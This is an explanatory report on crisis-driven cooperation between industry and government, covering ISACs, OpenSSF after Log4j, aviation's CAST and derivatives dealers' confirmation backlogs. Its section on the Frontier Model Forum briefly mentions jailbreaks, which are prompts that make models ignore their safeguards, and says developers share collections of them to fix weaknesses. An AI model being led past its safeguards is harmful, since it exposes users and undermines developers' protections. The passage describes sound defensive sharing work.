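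Microsoft denied that it had set a trap. Steve Faehl, who leads security for its federal business, said its "sole goal" had been to meet an urgent request from the administration while foreign hackers were attacking agencies. He said the offer cost Microsoft a lot, the company had no guarantee of renewals, and agencies were free to use other suppliers. In his view, they kept the upgrades because the products worked well. The Defense Department gave him some support, saying it had tested products from several suppliers and the upgrade was "crucial" to its security goals.

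The two sides agree on most of what happened but disagree about why. Microsoft's motives probably matter less than the terms of the deal. The company supplied the services it promised, and it gave the government better protection when officials badly wanted it. But the pledge stated only the value of Microsoft's contribution, not what agencies would owe after the free year. Officials could have asked for a fixed price after the trial or for help moving to another supplier. They had first asked for something better than either, then announced the compromise as a commitment to the public.

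The dependence is a security problem as well as a financial one. When most agencies rely on one supplier, a single flaw can expose many of them at once. In 2023 Chinese hackers used weaknesses at Microsoft to break into the email accounts of senior American officials, and a federal review board blamed avoidable errors by the company. No one has shown that the White House Offer caused that breach. But Senators Ron Wyden and Eric Schmitt had the same kind of risk in mind when they criticised the Defense Department in May 2024 for not using several suppliers.

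Nobody in government seems to have been responsible for the combined effect of the agencies' decisions. A White House official told ProPublica that "Microsoft alone was responsible" for the commitment and that each agency had made its own decision to accept it. That may accurately describe federal purchasing, but it means that agencies could each make a sensible choice and together make it harder for other suppliers to compete for government business. Lawyers also questioned whether the deals complied with procurement and antitrust law.

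Microsoft used the model again in June 2024, when it offered rural hospitals a year of free security software, also at the White House's request. In a later article, ProPublica compared the 2021 offer with the Trump administration's agreements to buy AI tools for federal agencies at nominal prices, such as $1 for OpenAI's ChatGPT and 47 cents for Google's Gemini. An agency that comes to rely on one of these tools for its daily work could face the same choice when the price goes up.

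### Open-source software after Log4j

The White House called companies together again on 13 January 2022, about a month after the disclosure of a serious flaw in log4j, a free component that programs use to keep records of their activity. Log4j is open-source, meaning anyone can read, reuse and change its code. People often maintain such components outside their day jobs, although OpenSSF's *The Open Source Software Security Mobilization Plan* (2022) estimates that open-source code makes up 70 to 90 percent of a typical collection of software. After a flaw like this one, many companies have to search their systems to find out whether they use the component.

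Officials, companies and open-source foundations met in January 2022 to discuss how to prevent flaws, find and fix them sooner, and get the fixes to users faster. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that the Linux Foundation had set up in 2020, took over the detailed work, and small teams of experts wrote a plan in a few weeks. OpenSSF released it on 12 May at a second meeting in Washington, which industry hosted. The Linux Foundation (2022) reported that more than 90 executives from 37 companies attended.

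The plan had ten parts and was far more specific than most of the 2021 pledges. Outside experts were to audit 50 critical open-source projects in the first year and up to 200 a year after that. Another part called for 30 to 40 specialists who could help a project's maintainers in an emergency. The plan estimated the cost at $68.4 million in the first year and $79.5 million in the second, and warned that these figures could be wrong by half in either direction. The second-year total left out one part that had not yet been priced and a one-time push on digital signatures, estimated at $10 million.

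Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware together pledged a little over $30 million, about a fifth of the plan's two-year cost. According to FedScoop's *Tech companies put initial $30M toward securing open source software supply chain*, the companies meant the money for all ten parts of the plan. It would have covered less than half of the first year's cost.

Two later documents show how far OpenSSF got: OpenSSF's *2022 Annual Report* (2022) and OpenSSF's *Secure Open Source Software Vision Brief 2023* (2023).

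| Part of the plan | First-year cost | Position by September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Security training for developers | $4.5 million | Courses running, with 20,019 developers enrolled; further proposals unfunded |
| Public dashboard of risks | $3.5 million | Prototype only |
| Digital signatures on software | $13 million | Free service running, used by more than 17,000 projects |
| Replacing error-prone programming languages | $5.5 million | A group set up to encourage projects to switch |
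| Emergency response team | $2.75 million | Still a proposal |
| Scanning for new flaws | $15 million | Partly running, through a project with its own funding |
| Outside audits of code | $11 million | Some funded; eight finished or under way in 2022 |
| Data on which projects are critical | $1.85 million | First list of 100 projects; more research planned |
| Lists of the components inside software | $3.2 million | OpenSSF paid for work on one tool |
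| Safer systems for distributing software | $8.1 million | Survey and guidance finished; money still needed for further work |

Some money clearly reached the audits and the component lists. The eight audits are well short of the plan's 50, although the plan allowed 12 to 18 months for the first "year" of work, with up to nine months for hiring alone. The eight audits still led to fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, nine of them high-risk or critical.

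The emergency team made the least progress relative to its planned cost. It was the second-cheapest part of the plan and would have been among the most useful in another crisis like Log4j, but at the end of 2022 its organisers still had to "secure funding", and OpenSSF was still calling it a proposal in 2023. Money may not have been the only obstacle, since the team needed skilled people who could drop their other work at short notice and keep an undisclosed flaw secret, even from their employers.

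The parts that did best mostly existed before the plan did. The signature service, Sigstore, opened for general use in October 2022, but Kubernetes, a widely used program for running large computer systems, was already using it when OpenSSF published the plan in May. OpenSSF also already had its training courses. This fits the point from research on policy windows that a solution often has to be ready before the crisis. It also makes it hard to say how much the January meeting contributed.

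It is also unclear whether Google, Microsoft and Amazon counted towards the $30 million any of the money they gave Alpha-Omega, the project that took on much of the work of finding flaws. Google and Microsoft started the project with $5 million in February 2022, after the White House meeting but before the plan. VentureBeat reported that Amazon had added $2.5 million by the end of the year, bringing the total to $8.5 million. Alpha-Omega gave open-source groups over $2 million in 2022 and, according to its *2023 Annual Report* (2024), almost $3 million in 2023.

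OpenSSF blamed the slow progress on "headwinds" and the economic position of the open-source community. The hold-out problem probably played a part too, since a company that uses log4j benefits from a safer version whether or not it helped pay for it. Unlike the banks in 1998, software companies did not expect a collapse within days if they failed to agree. Still, OpenSSF's supporters said in an informal poll that they already spent over $110 million on open-source security.

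Both organisations are still running. The Linux Foundation's *Linux Foundation Announces $12.5 Million in Grant Funding from Leading Organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million in March 2026 for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF to manage. That is less than a tenth of the two-year budget in the 2022 plan, and the grant does not show how many of the plan's ten parts are still active.

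## Do the information-sharing bodies founded after crises last, and do they work?

The bodies that companies set up to warn one another about attacks tend to last, as the Open Source Security Foundation has, and the oldest are over 25 years old. Their effectiveness is harder to judge because nobody outside hears about the attacks their warnings stop. Much of the public evidence therefore comes from the few schemes that government auditors have inspected.

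### How a warning travels

An ISAC works a little like a neighbourhood watch for one industry. Suppose criminals email a bank's staff a fake invoice that contains malicious software, and the bank's security team catches it.

1. The team reports the email to the ISAC, usually through a private website. The report includes technical traces called indicators, such as the sender's address, the server that the software tries to contact and a digital fingerprint of the file.
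2. Analysts at the ISAC remove the bank's name and anything else that could identify it or its customers. They compare the report with others and may add advice.
3. They label the warning to show how far members may pass it on.
4. Other members receive the warning and block the addresses. They can also search their old records for signs that the same criminals have already got in.
5. Members who find something report back, which helps the analysts tell a single incident from a campaign.

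Criminals often use the same servers and software against many targets, so a warning sent within hours can protect banks they haven't attacked yet.

Removing details to protect a victim's identity makes a warning less useful. A bank that receives only an address to block doesn't learn how the criminals got into the first bank or what they wanted, but those details would often identify the victim. In a small industry, competitors may guess the name anyway.

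### Why companies hold back

A report to an ISAC is a written record of when a company knew about a problem. That record could help someone who later sues the company, and a regulator that hears of the incident may make inquiries. In Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, its chief security officer, Errol Weiss, calls on the government to address the legal exposure that keeps companies from discussing sensitive incidents. The main American law protecting such exchanges lapsed temporarily in September 2025 (FDD, 2026) and was close to expiring again in November 2026 (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026).

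Companies also worry about their reputations, since customers may leave a bank that admits to a break-in. Even when companies are promised anonymity, they have to rely on the discretion of the people who handle their reports. The value of sharing "erodes quickly" when participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss to competitors, according to *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

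Some members take warnings without giving any. Suppose an ISAC has 100 members, and each discovers one attack a year. Reporting an attack costs a member $30,000 in staff time and legal advice, and saves each of the other members $1,000. If everyone reports, each member gains $99,000 from the others' reports, or $69,000 after the cost of its own. A member that reports nothing still gains the full $99,000 if the others report, but if all 100 members do the same, none of them gains anything.

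A rescue like the one in 1998 collapses if too many firms refuse, so each firm is under some pressure to take part. An ISAC gets only slightly worse each time a member stops sharing information, so it can continue for years with a few members doing most of the sharing. Membership fees help because they pay for analysts who collect information themselves. Small groups also help because the security staff know one another and notice who never contributes.

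### The meeting of February 2000

The idea of an ISAC came from a directive that President Clinton signed in May 1998. Private companies owned most of the banks, power lines and phone networks that officials worried about, so the directive encouraged the companies to design and set up a centre that would gather reports, remove sensitive details and pass warnings on. The financial sector opened its ISAC, FS-ISAC, in October 1999.

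In the second week of February 2000, floods of junk traffic knocked Yahoo, eBay, Amazon, CNN and other large websites offline for hours at a time. The attacker, a 15-year-old in Canada, had taken control of other people's computers and made them send requests to the same site at once. On 15 February, President Clinton met technology executives and security experts at the White House, where companies promised to set up a way to share information about attacks. In January 2001, 19 technology companies announced the IT-ISAC.

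The IT-ISAC is one of the few clear cases of an emergency meeting producing a lasting organisation. It was still taking part in policy debates in 2025, when it responded to a White House plan for AI. But the meeting was only partly responsible, because the government had been encouraging industries to form such centres since its 1998 directive, and the banks had opened theirs four months earlier. The attacks and the president's attention may have persuaded 19 technology companies, many of them rivals, to form one together.

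Attacks that flood their targets with junk traffic are still common. Sharing warnings was never likely to end them, because the traffic comes from poorly protected computers, and most of their owners don't belong to an ISAC.

An ISAC that relies on one funder can lose members quickly. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, stopped paying for the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments, and Utility Dive reports that many local governments had to leave. The organisation survived, and SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) lists it among the participants in a trial of AI tools for finding weaknesses in local governments' systems. Many local governments have fewer than five full-time security staff, so those that left were probably among the ones that most needed help.

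### Carmakers and the hacked Jeep

Carmakers formed the Auto-ISAC in August 2015, a month after a famous hack, so it can look like a response to that hack. In July, two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, had shown that they could take control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet. They got in through its entertainment system and cut the power while a journalist was driving it on a highway. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days.

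However, the industry's trade associations had announced plans for such a body in July 2014, a year before the demonstration, so the hack can't have given carmakers the idea, though it may have led them to move faster.

An ISAC also probably would not have solved the Jeep's problem. Miller and Valasek had been sharing their findings with Fiat Chrysler for months, and the company had already released a fix. But owners had to install it from a USB stick or take the car to a dealer, so most cars on the road were still vulnerable when the story came out. However, an ISAC could have helped other carmakers check whether their vehicles had a similar weakness.

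### What the auditors counted

The most detailed figures come from Automated Indicator Sharing, a free government service run by CISA that automates an ISAC's work. It passes threat indicators between organisations' computers in real time. The service started in 2016 under a law passed in 2015.

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general published an audit of the service in September 2024. The audit found that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022 and the number of shared indicators fell by 93 percent, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. Much of the drop in indicators occurred because a federal agency that the auditors did not name stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns.

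CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors, and in May 2022 it stopped promoting the service temporarily without explaining why. At least one major organisation learned of the service only through its own research. The auditors tried but failed to interview CISA's senior leaders about the pause. CISA accepted the audit's two recommendations, to recruit participants actively and to keep proper records of the service's costs.

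A year later, the DHS inspector general published a follow-up, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), with figures for a longer period.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
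| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Most of the apparent recovery in the last row came from one private cybersecurity platform that joined in March 2024. The platform added more than 4 million items to each of the service's two main collections, so without it the total would have been at most about 2.3 million. If the platform leaves, the numbers could collapse again, as they did when the federal agency stopped contributing.

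The shared information may not have been very useful even when participation and volume were rising, as they were in 2019 and 2020. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* describes an earlier audit of those two years, which found that the information "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". The number of indicators shared is therefore a poor measure of protection, because a million addresses that criminals have already abandoned are less useful than one good description of how they got in.

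The users who spoke to the auditors in 2025 were more positive and called the service an effective tool for protecting their systems. But the inspector general had asked 135 participants for their views, and only 10 responded, none of them federal agencies. People who answer an auditor's questions about a free service probably like it more than those who have stopped using it.

The service costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. Nobody has shown whether it stops serious break-ins, though stopping even one might make it good value. In September 2025 CISA said it had no immediate or near-term plans to close the service, and promised to finish weighing its costs and benefits by June 2026.

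### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

During a fast-moving attack, it helps to be able to ask the person who found an indicator what it means. On 5 August 2021, less than three weeks before companies announced their cybersecurity pledges at the White House, CISA founded the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) to bring together technical staff from government and industry. By May 2024, the JCDC had 321 partner organisations.

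The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, a panel of outside advisers, reviewed the JCDC in *Optimizing CISA’s Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (June 2024). People who briefed the panel praised the JCDC's work after Russia invaded Ukraine, when government and industry exchanged intelligence almost as events happened. The panel also credited the JCDC with substantial value during the Log4j emergency. In both cases, companies had a strong reason of their own to take part.

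The panel thought the JCDC worked less well between emergencies and spent time on policy that it should have spent on operations. Even its members weren't clear who could join or what they had to do to stay. The panel wanted written membership criteria within 60 days and an exercise at least twice a year. In February 2024, unnamed participants had told Politico that the JCDC was badly managed, slow to act on tips and short of technical experts, according to The Record's *CISA advisors urge changes to JCDC's goals, operations, membership criteria*.

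CISA's director, Jen Easterly, conceded that the government had not always been responsive or transparent. CISA (2024) replied to the panel in October that the JCDC had made "significant progress" in focusing on operations. The panel had little time to verify this claim because the Department of Homeland Security ended its members' appointments in January 2025.

The JCDC lost most of its support staff in July 2025. It had few federal employees and relied on contractors to write memos, arrange meetings and keep in touch with more than 100 other agencies. When the department failed to renew a contract in time, the number of contractors fell from over 100 to 10, according to a person who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA said it was acting to avoid any effect on its operations but would not say how.

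A cut like that can leave a list of 321 partners mostly unchanged. It is less certain that the remaining staff could coordinate the response to another emergency like Log4j, which took months of work, and the public would probably not find out until one happened.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board studied serious incidents after they happened and recommended changes, whereas ISACs pass on warnings during an attack. President Biden ordered the board's creation in May 2021, after the SolarWinds attack, and it began work in 2022. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) describes it as loosely modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Its members came from government and industry, and it could not compel anyone to give evidence.

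Biden ordered the board to begin with SolarWinds, but it never completed that review. It reported instead on Log4j, then on a group of young hackers called Lapsus$, and in 2024 on the Microsoft email break-in. The Microsoft report is the best evidence that the board was useful, because companies rarely publish findings that critical of themselves.

The board was investigating Salt Typhoon's intrusions into nine phone companies when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025. That day, the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees "effective immediately", according to Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025). His order removed the board's outside members. He cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

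In a 2025 letter, the Senate Homeland Security Committee complained that the dismissals had significantly affected the Salt Typhoon inquiry. A dismissed member told Axios (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025) that the board had needed a few years to settle how it investigates. Katie Moussouris, a former member, expected that any new members would have to start again with little more than interview notes. In February 2025 the department's nominee for deputy secretary said the department would rebuild the board "at the right time", according to Cybersecurity Dive. In September Greene said the board's future was still undecided.

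A new administration could dismiss all the board's members with a single memo because a president's order had created it. FS-ISAC and the IT-ISAC are independent of government, so no official can dismiss their members. That independence makes an ISAC harder to close, but it also means that no inspector general publishes figures on how well it works.

### Christchurch and the video of an attack

Social media companies have built something similar for terrorist videos, and they use part of it in public. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Fewer than 200 people watched it live, but others copied the video. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, blocking 1.2 million before anyone could see them and taking down the other 300,000 or so after they had appeared.

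Two months after the Christchurch mosque attacks, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, convened governments and companies in Paris. Seventeen governments, the European Commission and eight technology companies adopted the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments to stop terrorist content spreading online. The United States declined to join at first but joined in 2021.

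Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had already founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017. After the Christchurch Call, they made it an independent organisation with its own staff, and it adopted a protocol for incidents like the Christchurch attack. When an attacker's video starts to spread, the forum declares an incident and alerts its members. A company that finds a copy adds a hash, a short code that identifies the video, to a shared database. Other members can then check new uploads against the hash without sending each other the video.

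The forum first used the protocol in October 2019, after a gunman broadcast his attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany, on Twitch. About 2,200 people saw the recording before Twitch removed it. The forum used the protocol again after shootings in Glendale, Arizona, in 2020, and in Buffalo and Memphis in 2022.

The Buffalo shooting showed that companies had become much faster to respond, but also that the protocol has gaps. Twitch cut off the live broadcast within two minutes of the first shots. But someone had already saved a copy, and one version on Streamable, a smaller video site, drew more than three million views before the site took it down. Facebook users shared links to that version tens of thousands of times. A database of video fingerprints does little to stop people from sharing links to a site that hasn't checked its own uploads.

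The companies had also improved their own detection since 2019, so Twitch's speed wasn't due only to the protocol. But the protocol does better than most ISACs on the five questions for a lasting outcome. A particular kind of event triggers it, named companies have a task, and outsiders can see each time the forum uses it. Outsiders can also count how many people watched the video anyway, so they can see failures as well as successes.

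### AI developers share with one another

The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing the AI industry has to an ISAC. Its director, Chris Meserole, listed its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in June testimony to a congressional subcommittee on cybersecurity (Meserole, 2026). When the companies launched the Forum in July 2023, they gave it the job of building trusted ways to share information about safety. An information-sharing agreement took until March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says experts and lawyers spent the preceding year defining its scope.

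Members may share three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards
- threats, such as the methods of people trying to steal or manipulate a model
- dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack

The agreement also bars recipients from using the information to make a more capable product, though they can use it for purposes such as testing models, fixing weaknesses or improving safeguards. That restriction matters more here than it does for banks, because a description of what a rival's model can do is commercially valuable. It is also hard to enforce, because an engineer who has read about a rival's discovery can't forget it when working on something else.

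In a February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had used the agreement to share collections of jailbreaks, better safety procedures and information about security weaknesses, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum did not say how often members shared information, which of them contributed most or what they fixed as a result. The same kind of information exposed the problems with the government's automated system, and without it outsiders cannot tell whether the Forum has similar problems.

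The Forum's six members are also a small part of the industry, and they include neither Elon Musk's AI company nor any Chinese developer. As of February, the Forum planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced AI. Members of a small group can see who contributes and worry less about leaks. But a jailbreak can work on several companies' models, so a warning shared with only six companies may leave many users exposed.

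The Forum's brief of May 2026 usefully distinguishes between sharing information, reporting an incident to the government and responding to one. A company can be good at one and bad at another. Fiat Chrysler, for example, knew about the Jeep's flaw but couldn't fix the cars quickly. The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report to regulators. That concern is reasonable, although companies that would rather not report have an interest in raising it.

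### The AI-ISAC that has yet to open

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC to share warnings about AI threats across US critical infrastructure. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. That would help with threats that cross industries, but its members would have less in common than a group of banks does. The IT-ISAC took a different view in its response, *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*.

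The AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened by early December 2026. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that on 3 February Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and said he did not know when it would be finished. He told reporters that the agencies involved were circulating a draft memo and that several options were still open.

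The government has since given parts of the job to other bodies. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that people find with AI, according to the White House (2026). CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reported in July that it was already receiving reports of flaws and deciding which to fix first. This work is useful, but it covers only flaws that AI helps find in ordinary software, not the full range of threats to and from AI systems. The Treasury runs Gold Eagle, and Mondaq notes that commentators questioned this choice because neither AI nor cybersecurity is among the department's main areas of expertise. Participants also have to work out how Gold Eagle fits with FS-ISAC.

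In October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). CISA, which has run most of the government's earlier sharing schemes, was missing from public discussions of the task force. Experts said the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). On 12 November the task force discussed national standards for reporting AI incidents and ways for infrastructure companies to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. The meeting produced no rule on who must report, what they must report or when (Campus Technology, 2026, *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting*).

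Andersen had said in February that the government wanted to get the AI-ISAC right so that the industry would not feel it needed to create "a separate, parallel group". By then the Frontier Model Forum's members had been sharing information under their own agreement for almost a year.

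## Which meetings were followed by measured improvement?

After meeting officials, US airlines and Wall Street's derivatives dealers each accepted a numerical target and let someone else track their progress, which the Frontier Model Forum has not done. The rate of fatal airline accidents fell by more than half in ten years, and the dealers cut their oldest unsigned trades by 94 percent in thirteen months. It is less clear how much of this improvement the meetings caused, and the derivatives market proved dangerous in ways the dealers' target did not cover.

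### A thousand people and 173 initiatives

Accidents on scheduled US airlines killed 264 people in 1994. The transportation secretary, Federico Peña, responded with a safety summit in Washington on 9 and 10 January 1995. According to FlightGlobal, about 1,000 airline executives, pilots, manufacturers and safety officials attended and produced 70 recommendations. One speaker remarked that none of the technology initiatives under discussion was new. Jim Hall, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, complained in The Christian Science Monitor's *Will New Air Safety Measures Fly?* (1995) that the agenda left out airline management and the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of airlines. Hall did not think the industry could reach the summit's goal of zero accidents without addressing both.

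The government turned the summit's ideas into 173 initiatives with deadlines. Lopez reported that more than 100 of them were due by 30 September 1995. By December, officials counted only 91 as due by then and had completed 70 of those, according to AVweb's *Report from the Aviation Safety Initiative Review* (1995). That 77 percent completion rate is respectable, but it doesn't measure whether flying became safer.

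The death toll didn't show that either. It fell to 175 in 1995, according to the NTSB's *Airline Fatalities in 1995 Declined to 175 Persons* (1996), but 160 of those people died in a single crash in Colombia. In 1996, a ValuJet crash in Florida and the explosion of TWA Flight 800 off Long Island together killed 340 people. One or two crashes account for most of any year's deaths, so a single year's total is poor evidence for or against a safety plan.

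After the TWA explosion, President Clinton set up a commission under Vice President Al Gore. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) put the fatal accident rate at 0.3 per million departures and noted that it had barely changed in two decades. If the rate stayed there, more flights would mean more crashes. The commission proposed cutting it by 80 percent within ten years. This target was less ambitious than zero accidents, but it was more useful because people could measure their progress toward it.

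The commissioners wanted government to set goals and work out with industry how to meet them. They pointed to Boeing, which had agreed to modify the rudders of hundreds of its 737s and would finish many of them before the government could have completed a rule. They expected the government to "use its full authority to enforce the law" against companies that refused to cooperate. They also asked the transportation secretary to report publicly on progress every year.

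### How the airlines chose what to fix

The FAA, NASA and a coalition of airlines and manufacturers formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997 and adopted the commission's goal. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described how CAST worked in AeroSafety World (2007). Membership was voluntary and included the pilots' and air traffic controllers' unions. Each organisation sent a senior official who could commit it to act, and nobody could pass on sensitive data without the owner's consent.

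The work went in five steps:

1. Analysts listed the fatal accidents and destroyed aircraft of 1987 to 1996 and assigned each accident to one type.
2. A team studied one type at a time. It began with crashes in which the crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. The team took ten well-documented cases, wrote out the chain of events in each and looked for every point where something had gone wrong, including some that the original investigators had not mentioned. It then proposed 106 possible fixes and scored each for effectiveness.
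3. A second team asked whether each fix was practical. Could the airlines afford it, would it work in daily operations, and could they do it without waiting years for a new regulation? The team reduced the list to eight projects, each with a plan stating who would do what, by when and at what cost.
4. A permanent data team ranked projects across all accident types. It gave every past accident a score for severity and estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk of that accident.
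5. The data team then tracked which projects the members had carried out and recalculated how much risk remained.

To illustrate the ranking with invented numbers, suppose two past accidents have severity scores of 100 and 50. Better training would have had a 40 percent chance of preventing the first and a 20 percent chance of preventing the second, so it removes 40 plus 10, or 50 of the 150 points of risk. A warning device would have had a 90 percent chance of preventing the second accident but no effect on the first, so it removes 45. The training ranks higher, but if it costs three times as much, the device is the better purchase. CAST made a similar comparison, which it called "return on safety", and rejected proposals that would have cost a lot for little extra protection.

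CAST later applied the method to landing accidents, loss of control, turbulence and runway collisions. By October 2007 it had completed 40 of its 65 projects. It estimated that the whole plan would cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year in accident costs.

### How much safer, and why?

Fatal accidents in US commercial aviation fell sharply, but not by as much as the government had aimed for. From 1994 to 1996, there were an average of six fatal accidents and 266 deaths a year. In the three years to 2007, the averages were two accidents and 28 deaths. The Transportation Department's scorecard for fiscal 2007, *Percentage of Performance Targets Met or Not Met*, gives a three-year average of 0.022 fatal accidents per 100,000 departures, more than double the target of 0.010.

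Officials have given three different figures for the improvement. The Transportation Department reported a 63 percent drop in accidents, but its own target implies a starting rate of about 0.05, and a fall from there to 0.022 is closer to 56 percent. CAST's own data team estimated that its projects had removed 73 percent of the risk. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* gives an 83 percent reduction in the risk of death between 1998 and 2008.

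The FAA also changed its measure soon after the accident rate began to rise. The rate reached a low of 0.017 in 2005, and the agency missed its targets in 2006 and 2007. From fiscal 2008 it instead counted deaths per 100 million people on board, according to *Detailed Information on the FAA Aviation Safety Assessment*. The change was reasonable, because the old measure counted an accident that killed one person the same as a crash that killed everyone on board. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reported that the only fatal accident that year had involved a mechanic who fell while closing the door of a parked plane. But the timing was awkward, and the new measure made it harder to follow progress against the 1997 goal.

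CAST probably contributed less to the improvement in the early years than in the later ones. By April 2000, the teams had begun carrying out fixes for only two of the six problems in commercial aviation, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000). But by fiscal 2001 the accident rate had already fallen by about a quarter from its implied starting point.

Better equipment explains part of the improvement. By 2007 every American airliner had a system that compared the plane's position with a database of mountains and buildings and warned the crew of a coming collision. Engines had become so reliable that a pilot could go a whole career without seeing one fail. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette also mentioned luck, which is reasonable when there are only two or three fatal accidents a year.

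The effects of equipment and cooperation are hard to separate, though. Some of CAST's projects involved installing equipment, and the FAA had its own rule on terrain warnings. *Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST)*, a page based on an FAA fact sheet from 2016, attributes the 83 percent to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", but doesn't specify how much each contributed.

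The evidence is clearer for specific problems that airlines found in their own flight data and then fixed. US Airways found from recordings of hundreds of flights that many of its planes were approaching Charlotte, North Carolina, too fast and too steeply, though none had crashed. The FAA changed the approach procedure, and the airport installed a system to guide planes in at the right angle. *U.S. on Pace to Cut Accidents by 80%* (AviationPros, 2006) reports that United found as many flights at the wrong altitude in a month of computer records as its pilots had reported in a year, and that it ended the problem with training and new procedures. Both airlines could check their flight recordings to see whether the fix had worked. Airlines later pooled such data, and by 2016 the shared system covered carriers with 99 percent of US commercial operations, according to the road safety agency NHTSA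 (2016).

CAST was still operating two decades after its founding, with a new goal of halving the risk of death between 2010 and 2025. Even with CAST in place, emergency meetings were still needed, and in 2009 the FAA summoned the airlines again for a "Call to Action."

### Fourteen dealers and their unsigned trades

The New York Fed's meeting on credit derivatives took place before anything had failed. A credit default swap, the most common credit derivative, works like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller compensates the buyer if the bond's issuer defaults. After agreeing on a swap, the two firms are supposed to confirm it by checking that they have recorded the same terms and signing.

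By September 2005, the 14 largest dealers had 153,860 unconfirmed credit derivative trades, more than they traded in a month, according to GAO's *Credit Derivatives* (2007). About 41 percent were more than 90 days old. A British official called the backlog "an accident waiting to happen". Two firms might disagree about what they had bought and not discover it until a default, when millions were at stake.

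Confirmations were late partly because dealers were still faxing them to customers while the average number of trades at a large firm more than doubled in a year, to 1,450 a week. The other cause was hedge funds' habit of passing their side of a trade to someone else without telling the original dealer. Sometimes the dealer found out only when a premium arrived from a firm it had never made that trade with, which could take 90 days or more because payments were quarterly. These transfers accounted for 13 percent of trading but 40 percent of the confirmations that were more than 30 days late.

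The standard contract already required the dealer's consent. But a dealer that insisted on it might lose the hedge fund's business to a less strict competitor, so no dealer could stop the practice alone. American bank regulators had known of the backlogs since late 2003, and the British regulator wrote to dealers about them in February 2005. Pressing the dealers one at a time didn't solve the problem, and no regulator supervised all 14.

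In August, Timothy Geithner, the New York Fed's president, invited them to a meeting on 15 September, together with their American, British, German and Swiss regulators. They had about a month's notice, compared with a few hours in 1998. The New York Fed's *Statement Regarding Meeting on Credit Derivatives* (2005) mentioned "concrete steps" without naming any, and was nearly as vague as the White House's press release after the Salt Typhoon meeting of 2024.

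In a letter to Geithner on 4 October, the Major Dealers (2005), as the 14 firms called themselves, promised that by 31 January 2006 each would cut by 30 percent the number of its confirmations that were more than 30 days late. They would send regulators figures within ten business days of the end of every month. From 24 October they would refuse a transfer unless the firm making it had signed the industry's new consent procedure or the original dealer had already agreed in writing. They would also make their active clients use an electronic confirmation system. The dealers warned that one or more major defaults could make them miss the deadlines.

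They did much better than they had promised.

| Date | Target cut | Trades unconfirmed for more than 30 days | Actual cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2005 | None | 97,650 | None |
| 31 January 2006 | 30% | 45,288 | 54% |
| 30 April 2006 | 50% | 27,405 | 72% |
| 30 June 2006 | 70% | 15,997 | 84% |
| 31 October 2006 | None | 5,558 | 94% |

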